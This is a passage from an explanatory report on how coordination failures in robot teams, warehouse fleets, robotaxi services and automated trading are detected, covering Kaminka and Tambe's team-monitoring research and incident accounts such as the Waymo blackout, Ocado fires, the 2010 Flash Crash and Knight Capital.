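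"Quick" is their description, not a measured time, and the observers had only three helicopters to follow in these examples. The way-point case also started with an ordinary fault, since a lone helicopter with the same sensor failure would have flown too far. But the observers could spot the fault because they could compare the two attackers.

The researchers therefore built software that makes this comparison. In a team, all members should be following the same team plan. A monitor works out from each member's behaviour which plans it could be following and checks whether they match. The difficulty is that different plans can look the same from outside:

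| Team plan | Scout | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | flies | fly |
| Wait at the way-point | flies ahead | land |
| Halt on orders from base | lands | land |
| Join the scout | lands | fly |

A monitor is sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses no failures. Kaminka and Tambe first had one attacker monitor the team in all eight combinations of which members detected the way-point. The members disagreed about the plan in six of these.

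Under an optimistic rule, the attacker assumed as much agreement as its observations allowed. This rule never raises a false alarm, because when the members agree, an explanation in which they agree always fits. But it missed two of the six failures. In one of them, the scout had detected the way-point and both attackers had missed it, but all three helicopters were flying and looked just like a formation. Under a pessimistic rule, the attacker assumed as much disagreement as possible. It caught all six failures but also raised an alarm in both of the combinations where everyone agreed.

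Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on the level of agreement can be both sound and complete. If a teammate behaves identically under two plans, the monitor has the same evidence whether or not the teammate is following the right one, so the rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. When both rules are used together, a failure that both report is certain, and if neither reports one, there is none. Somebody has to check only when the rules disagree, which happened in four of the eight combinations.

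Spreading the monitoring among the team members removes the conflict under certain conditions. When the scout also monitored with the optimistic rule, it caught both failures that the attacker had missed. In the case of the three flying helicopters, the scout was following the waiting plan, under which attackers land, so attackers that were still flying could not be following the same plan. The scout caught all six failures in this scenario, but it would not catch every possible one. If only the attackers received an order to halt, their landing would look to the scout like waiting at the way-point. The attackers would detect that failure instead, because a scout with the same order would have landed too.

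The general result requires that, for every pair of plans, at least one team member behaves visibly differently under one plan than under the other. If everyone watches these key members with the optimistic rule, at least one agent detects each disagreement and nobody raises a false alarm. This works because each agent knows its own plan for certain. The proof also assumes that the true plan is always among those the monitor considers and that the team does not split into sub-teams with different plans. An agent that detects a failure must still report it, which is difficult if the failure is a broken radio.

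Robots that share space often must not do the same thing at once, so the software has to check that they differ rather than agree. This swaps the guarantees. Assuming as much agreement as possible now catches every violation but can raise false alarms, while assuming as much disagreement as possible raises no false alarms but can miss violations. Kaminka and Tambe left open whether distributing the monitoring would help here.

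A central fleet manager that receives every robot's plan doesn't have to guess what the robots intend, as long as the reports arrive and are correct. Kaminka and Tambe had complete records of their football players' plans and measured how long players took to agree again after one of them changed plan. The defenders in their 1997 team took 57.5 time steps on average without communication and 6.8 with it. The 1998 players, who were better at observing the game themselves, took 13.0 and 4.0. Even a good team disagrees briefly when it changes plan, so an alarm for every disagreement would mostly be a nuisance. How long a disagreement lasts is more informative.

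However, a team can agree and still fail. Comparing members doesn't reveal a common-cause failure that affects them all in the same way, as when all three helicopters missed the way-point and flew on together. In another case, the scout never located the enemy and kept searching while the attackers waited, and all of them were still in agreement. Detecting these failures requires measuring progress towards the goal.

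### Predicting jams in warehouses

Warehouse software plans the robots' routes, so it can look for a deadlock before one forms. Rathi's algorithm checks whether the planned routes would put two guided vehicles in the same place at the same time, including on stretches they would enter from opposite ends, and if so, it reroutes a vehicle. In simulations, this raised throughput and avoided deadlocks.

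The MIT and Symbotic system tries to prevent jams by choosing which robots go first. It plans one robot's route at a time, and each robot has to avoid the routes of those planned before it, so a bad order can cause long detours and jams. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposes the order. The software plans 20 steps ahead and replans after the robots have carried out five.

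In simulations with 80 to 120 robots, Zheng and colleagues measured an average throughput gain of 25% over the same planner with random orders. The gain ranged from 3% with 80 robots in a layout based on an Amazon warehouse to 80% with 120 robots in the more obstructed Symbotic-style layout. When they ran every method at its own best fleet size and planning distance, their system beat the next best method by only about 6% in the Amazon-style layout and 4% in the Symbotic-style one. Even that could be valuable. Zheng says in MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* that an extra 2 or 3% can have a huge impact in a giant warehouse. Symbotic funded the research, and the system is still far from real-world use.

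Each round of planning in the main tests took 0.65 to 1 second, but Cathy Wu, the project's senior author, says in MIT News' *New AI model could streamline operations in a robotic warehouse* (2024) that robots in working warehouses are replanned about every 100 milliseconds. The article describes an earlier MIT project supported by Amazon. Its software might divide 800 robots into groups of 40, and a neural network predicts which group would gain most from new routes. In simulations, this approach cleared congestion up to four times faster than strong conventional methods, or 3.5 times faster after counting the network's computing time.

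Amazon's DeepFleet models learn from records of past robot movements to predict the next 60 seconds. Amazon knows which algorithms its robots run, but according to Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power. Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had left out of the training. The best model's predicted paths were off by nearly 9 metres on average, even after correcting for differences in timing, but its prediction of congestion delay was within 3.4% of the true value. The model may therefore be better at predicting how slow a floor will get than which two robots will block each other.

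In 2025 Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve its fleet's travel efficiency by 10%. The *DeepFleet* paper reports only prediction errors, so readers cannot use it to check that figure.

### What the software leaves to people

Some failures involve things that nobody put in the model. *Lessons Learned from Large-Scale Mobile Robot Deployments in Warehouse Environments* (Elliott, Raimbert and colleagues) describes a fleet of more than 30 robots that drove to shelves and waited for human pickers to load them. The simulator assumed that a picker would walk to the nearest visible robot. Real pickers headed for clusters of robots, where they could pick more items in less time, and walked past robots standing alone. The team found the mistake by comparing simulated with real output and by watching the pickers. A wait-for graph of the robots would not have revealed it, because the robots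 were waiting for people.

The same team chose to handle only some data problems with software. Item locations often arrived in inconsistent formats, so the team wrote software to interpret them. Missing data, such as a product number, was rarer and harder to resolve, so they had the system flag those orders for people with carts. Bainbridge described this division of labour, in which people get the cases that designers could not automate.

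The software can also cause a standstill. When the MIT and Symbotic planner has no workable route for a robot, it adds waits to prevent collisions. With 120 robots in the Symbotic-style layout, the order it chose left at least one robot without a workable route in 97% of planning rounds. Zheng and colleagues point out that the waits do not guarantee progress, so robots caught in a loop may stall or keep circling, though they found this uncommon in their tests.

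A detector that relies on the planner's records repeats any errors in them. If the records place a robot one aisle away from its real position, the wait-for graph is wrong too, and the error that caused the jam may also keep the alarm from sounding. A count of orders arriving at the packing stations comes from a separate source, so it can reveal the problem even when every robot's status looks normal.

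Controllers also need to understand what the software is doing before they overrule it. A robot driving away from its goal may be lost, or it may be making room for the robots behind it, in which case stopping it would prolong the jam. A neural network's decisions can be hard to interpret, and MIT News reports that the researchers on the earlier project hoped to derive simple rules from their network. When congestion or a collision can't be controlled, a company may have to shut down the whole warehouse for hours while people fix the problem by hand, according to MIT News.

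## Incident reports: warehouse robots and robotaxis

Companies rarely publish accounts of such shutdowns. Outsiders usually learn that a robot fleet has failed only when someone has to call the fire brigade or the robots block a public road, so most recorded cases are of those two kinds. Some were not coordination failures, but they are still worth examining because people had to detect them through the same five steps, and a few of the reports give times to the minute.

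### Two warehouse fires

The online grocer Ocado ran a warehouse in Andover, in southern England, where hundreds of robots picked goods while driving across the top of two storage grids. Each grid was about 120 by 80 metres and 6 metres high, and people could not get inside them. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), electrical arcing while a robot was charging started a fire at 1:41 one night in February 2019.

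The building had a system that sampled the air for smoke to give early warning, but it did not detect the fire. An engineer saw the fire at 2:15, 34 minutes after it started. Ocado's cameras had recorded it from the start, and the fire service later used the footage to reconstruct what happened. The third step of detection, turning a record into an alarm, was missing.

The fifth step then took nearly as long as the first four. Ocado's engineers tried to deal with the fire themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly. They turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service only when they realised the fire was still burning, about an hour after ignition. Crews from seven fire services fought the fire over four days, but it destroyed the building. A second report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation*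 (2019), names the late call and the sprinkler shut-off as contributory factors and concludes that by then the service's crews could not have saved the warehouse.

The fire was not a coordination failure, since a robot charging alone could have caught fire in the same way. But a fault in one robot became very expensive because the grids packed goods tightly, without the aisles that separate racks in a traditional warehouse.

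The second fire, at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London, on 16 July 2021, seems much more like a coordination failure. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes it to a collision of three robots. The company credits its fire measures, many introduced after a safety review in 2019, with limiting the damage to less than 1% of the grid. The site was operating again two days later. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) adds that the call came at 12:42, about 800 staff left before the crews arrived, and firefighters brought the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning.

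Neither account gives the cause of the collision, the time between the collision and the call, or who noticed first. Without the cause, nobody outside Ocado can tell whether it was a coordination failure or a fault in one robot. It was a coordination failure if the control software sent two robots to the same spot, but better traffic planning would not have prevented the collision if one robot's brakes failed and it ran into its neighbours.

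### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Much more information is available about the evening of 20 December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis blocked junctions across San Francisco. A fire at a substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits for the answer.

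According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, a rough timeline. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article, adds text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana.

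| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights are out, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| about 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city and monitoring the situation |
| about 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
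| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a Waymo is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana replies that all the reported locations are clear |

The rising number of requests was the sign of trouble. Each request reached Waymo's systems, so the first two steps of detection worked. But Waymo had no automatic alert for a sudden increase in questions about dark signals until it added one after the incident. Such an alert would catch the surge in the queue calculation within minutes.

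Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge. It has not published when its staff understood what was happening, and they spent part of that time deciding what to do. At a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Sam Cooper of Waymo's incident response programme said the company did not pause the service at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo also said that the power company's forecasts for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

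Detection failed at the fifth step for city staff, who could see the stalled cars but struggled to reach anyone who could move them. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, said at the hearing that problems began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Lurie texted Mawakana instead, and Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes after his first text. Lurie later said that Waymo had complied with a request to clear the roads, while Waymo attributed the suspension in its filing to conditions on the streets, and the order of events fits both accounts.

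Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops that the regulator defines as "stoppage events". In a stoppage event, the car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to fetch a car. It also says Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It mistakenly says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops.

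Even the number of stops is hard to interpret because a two-minute threshold, like the time limit for a blocked aisle, counts some ordinary waiting. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle in front. A robotaxi stuck behind a stalled robotaxi therefore counts the same as one waiting for an assistant, so the total doesn't show how many Waymos were blocking other Waymos.

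### Disagreement about the cause

The first outside explanations were wrong or at least incomplete. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and cut the cars off from their assistants. A day later, Waymo pointed to the backlog instead.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. Waymo's description of the backlog largely supports his diagnosis. It is easier to say in hindsight that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner, since by its account the cars had crossed dark signals for hours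 without notable trouble. But the company had let its fleet grow without an alert for the surge in requests that eventually overwhelmed its assistants, and large power cuts are not rare in California.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in the Chronicle's article that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the confirmation checks. This is compatible with Koopman's view, because Waymo could have prevented the backlog either by answering more confirmation requests or by having the cars send fewer of them.

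It is difficult to judge whether more staff would have been enough. The figures that Waymo published in February 2026 work out to about 43 vehicles per assistant, but they include parked cars. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and serve the same pool of requests as their American colleagues. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined at the March hearing to give the ratio of assistants to the total operating fleet.

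A rough calculation shows that the ratio explains little. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a full minute of an assistant's time, the total would have been about 117 hours of work. The usual 70 or so assistants could have finished that in an hour and 40 minutes, and Waymo kept its service running for almost six hours of the blackout. The number on duty that day may have been different, and stuck cars may have sent repeated requests, but the daily total alone would not have overwhelmed a team of that size. The requests probably came in bunches, took unusually long to answer, or could go to only some of the assistants. The last is plausible because, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the system matches each request only with an available assistant who has the right certification.

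The letter also says that Waymo plans its staffing using past requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage. Such forecasts work well for ordinary evenings. Cars also normally resolve the vast majority of their own questions before an assistant replies. During the blackout, the number of requests rose, and many of them depended on a human answer because cars that had asked for confirmation at dark signals waited for it.

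In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible reason for the delays. He notes that companies in this industry often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. A poor system could make the delays much longer than a shortage of staff would.

Smith was also struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith speculates that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent. For example, an assistant who answers the fifth car in a line cannot get it moving while the first is still waiting. This speculation fits the way Waymo's assistants work, but Waymo also has incident managers and an Event Response Team. Mawakana texted that evening that teams were finding and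 resolving new blockages in real time. So some people at Waymo were looking at more than one car, though the company has not said whether they could change the order in which assistants answered requests.

The blackout began as a common-cause failure and became a coordination failure. Dark traffic signals prompted all the requests, but a single robotaxi would probably have had its answer within seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from other cars' requests in the queue and, on some streets, from other cars blocking the road.

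### What Waymo changed

Besides the new alert, Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars there the reason the signals are dark. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage, cars that encounter dark signals do not need to contact an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing operational problems.

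The marking reduces the number of questions, and the alert fixes the third step of detection for this type of surge. However, a person no longer checks some of the crossings that the cars used to refer to assistants. Those checks were not always right. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Whether removing the check makes blackouts safer depends on how often assistants caught real mistakes, which Waymo has not published.

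Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings and Koopman propose additional permits for companies whose fleets grow beyond a certain size. The proposal makes sense for such failures, because a procedure that is harmless when fifty cars follow it may block a city when a thousand do. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed attention in its current rule-making.

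### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the outage began at 8:57 p.m. and that the city had more than 1,000 of these vehicles. Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure* cites the traffic police as saying that at least 100 were affected. Some stopped on an expressway, where other vehicles hit them from behind, but the police reported no injuries.

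As far as the public record shows, people on the road raised the alarm by reporting the stationary cars to the police. Police officers and Apollo Go staff then went to the scene. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that passengers said the app still showed their trips as normal and that they could not reach customer service for long periods. When City News Service asked about the failure, a customer service representative did not know of any widespread malfunction and could look into a case only with a vehicle number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

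The third step failed here, at least for passengers and customer service, because their displays did not show that many cars had stopped at once. Baidu's engineers may have known within seconds, but no public information shows when they found out. Some cars stood for more than half an hour, and Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours.

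The police called the Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan a system failure. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a cloud communication or software fault triggered a "safe stop" in each car. Cheng's *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (2026) reports that three days later, Apollo Go had not given a formal public response and the investigation was still under way.

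If the analysts are right, this was a common-cause failure, since each car would have stopped on an empty road too. Hiring more remote assistants would not have helped much if the cars had lost contact with them. A better remedy would be to change where the cars stop, because a hundred cars stopped in traffic lanes can close several main roads at once, while a single one is a nuisance to the drivers behind it. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue, needs a minimum standard. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not should fail that standard.

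### The Fourth of July gridlock

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. The traffic lights were working this time. According to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, some had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses.

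*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that then ran out of charge in the traffic and stopped in the road. People nearby noticed that some had not moved for as long as 20 minutes, and angry drivers got out to shout at them before realising that nobody was inside. Waymo employees and firefighters needed several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours.

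This looks like a cascade. Waiting in the jam drained the batteries, cars with empty batteries made the jam worse, and the cars behind them had to wait longer. But a crowd of that size would have caused heavy traffic even without robotaxis, and there is no public estimate of how much the robotaxis added to it.

Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, said firefighters have seen a related pattern, in which the first Waymo in a long line cannot determine how to proceed and the rest stop behind it in a "chain reaction". The robots queued behind the deadlocked warehouse crossing were stuck in the same way. A video accompanying Wang's report on the March hearing shows an even clearer example. Two Waymos that seem to have hit each other are blocking a residential street, and a third appears to have stopped because it sensed them.

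Waymo has not published when its staff noticed the July jam. The signs should have been available early, since an electric car measures its own charge and Waymo can locate its vehicles. By Waymo's description, the alert it added after the blackout responds to a surge in questions about dark traffic signals, so the July jam would not have triggered it. Detecting the jam required a more general measure of progress, like those used in warehouse software, such as the number of cars in one area that had made no progress for ten minutes. Waymo responded to Lurie's letter by pointing to other large events it had served successfully and promising to work with the city on the lessons.

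In the most recent regulatory action, in November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nothing in the report suggests a coordination failure, since a car could misread a construction zone with no other robotaxi nearby.

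### How much operators disclose

The Andover fire is the only one of these incidents with a detailed public account by an outside body. The local fire authority approved £164,000 for a review team, which obtained Ocado's camera footage and sprinkler data. The Building Research Establishment separately examined how the building had performed. The fire service said it had to weigh the public interest in publishing the cause against Ocado's commercial interests. The public knows about the 34 minutes before anyone saw the fire and the five minutes without sprinklers because the service published its findings.

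The robotaxi record depends much more on what companies choose to release. When the California regulator first asked how many Waymo cars had stalled in the blackout, Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote assistants step in, and all refused to say.

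Near misses are even harder to find. Markey had also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Aurora listed no events in its reply and repeated that its specialists only give advice while the truck stays in control. Companies could answer in more detail. Waymo says in its letter that it logs and regularly audits every interaction between an assistant and a car. Those logs probably include jams that assistants cleared before anyone outside the company noticed, and they could show how quickly supervisors catch failures that never become incidents.

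## Incident reports: automated trading

Failures in automated trading leave a better public record than failures of robot fleets. Exchanges log every trade, and regulators can demand a firm's internal records and publish what they find. Their reports often give times to the minute, and sometimes to the second.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The drop briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. An edited summary of their report, reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traces the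 crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

Investors were already nervous that day about European debt. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

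That rule created a feedback loop with other firms' programs. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Some of the buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They soon resell the contracts, often to one another, and each resale adds to the volume. If the volume doubles to 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyers want to keep the contracts.

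High-frequency traders rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts combined. After buying about 3,300, they began selling too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this trading to passing a hot potato. By then the waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million. The company's selling program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

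The crash fits the definition of an emergent coordination failure well, since the selling program and the trading firms' programs all did what their designers intended. It also resembles a livelock, because heavy activity did not mean progress. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The number of contracts reaching buyers who meant to keep them would have been a better measure of progress. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000, a gap that a risk desk could not see from prices and volumes alone.

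At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price stabilised and then rose. The selling program ran until about 2:51, so it sold into a rising market for several minutes.

The fall in prices had already spread to shares, because some firms had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms traded by hand but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, and a significant number withdrew from the market altogether.

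Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, much like a robotaxi's cautious stop. But sell orders kept arriving after many of the buyers had gone. Some were filled at placeholder quotes as low as a penny a share, while some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled the more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

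### The dispute over causes

Economist Donald Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) gives the simplest account: selling raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. Many people in the industry blamed high-frequency traders instead. In a June 2010 survey cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors.

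After studying records of every E-Mini trade over four days, the same researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders were quick to take the last few contracts available at a given price, just before the price moved. This slightly speeds up price changes in a calm market, but pushes the price down further in a falling one. Kyle adds in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

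According to the researchers' slides for *The Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders behaved the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. If so, a supervisor at one of their firms who compared the trading program's behaviour with its usual pattern would have found little wrong, even though the market around it had changed.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says that the crash had no single culprit. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told regulators that its markets had functioned properly. That is compatible with the regulators' account, since an exchange can match every order correctly while the price collapses. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market on many days, including 6 May, by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year. How much such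 orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. The selling program, the thin market and the rapid resale all seem to have contributed, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to measure its effect. Kirilenko and colleagues also wanted to estimate how much high-frequency trading costs the slower firms that normally steady prices, but the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

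Breakdowns smaller than the 2010 flash crash happen more often than its fame suggests. A study by Gao and Mizrach, described in doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*, found some in US shares every year from 1993 to 2011.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how an incomplete software update cost the firm over $460 million.

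Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. An order with that marker therefore ran the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. The old function also no longer stopped when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked completion and had not retested the function.

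The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the order-sending software and an error, "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. It sent 97 of them before trading began at 9:30. The emails went to people who could have used the information, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, nothing marked them as urgent, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

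After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not show the account's $2 million limit, so a viewer had to remember it. The screen also lagged when volume was high, and the account mixed trades from several sources, which made them hard to trace.

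Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, after about 45 minutes, it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

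The eighth server would have done the same if it had been the only one, so this was not a coordination failure between servers. But comparing the servers would have exposed the fault, as it did with Kaminka and Tambe's helicopters, because seven were handling the marked orders normally and one was not. The SEC suggests the even simpler check of comparing the orders entering the software with those leaving it.

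Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the firm responded to such events by preventing the exact problem from recurring, but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. Waymo's alert for questions about dark traffic signals has the same weakness.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

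A trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,700. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. Its price feed was down, so the software had used a price of −1 and the field showed −58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen had the correct total.

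| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | The team that monitors such orders is on leave, and a member of another desk takes over |
| 8:54 | The trader starts entering the order by hand |
| 8:56 | One window lists 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible, and the trader clicks through it |
| 8:56:40 | The first of 284 alerts about orders above $25 million reaches the covering desk, which does not pass them on |
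| 9:07 | The trader notices a position that should not exist |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the order |
| 9:31 | A separate risk team emails the covering desk |

Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, should have reported that the whole order exceeded $100 million, but it said only that the total could not be found because of missing market data.

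A shorter list might not have been enough. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a second window that showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK" there too. In an incident in November 2020, another trader had closed a warning window and explained that traders saw it frequently because of data problems. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but one trader's explanation is not enough to establish it.

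Neither team responsible for monitoring the orders caught the error. The covering desk mainly watched clients' orders. Its staff noticed that European prices were falling and searched the newswires for a reason, while the 284 alerts on their monitoring system pointed to a single trader at their own firm. The risk team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the money involved. Nobody answered the team's email, and it didn't follow up until four hours later.

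The trader found the mistake about 15 minutes after entering the order, while checking a junior colleague's work on a different screen. The screen should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices that was growing fast. The screen used the desk's actual positions, so the missing price that had spoiled the first check did not affect it.

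By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a European index had dropped by just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger, but hard blocks had stopped $248 billion of the order at the start, and later checks suspended many of the remaining orders. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day, which left time to notice the problem.

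The incident began with an input error that passed through several linked systems. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm had tested each system separately but had not tested how an order moved through all of them.

### Two smaller failures at the same firm

The firm's May 2018 incident depended more on the relationship between two orders. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so the firm had to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The two orders would have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each was too large.

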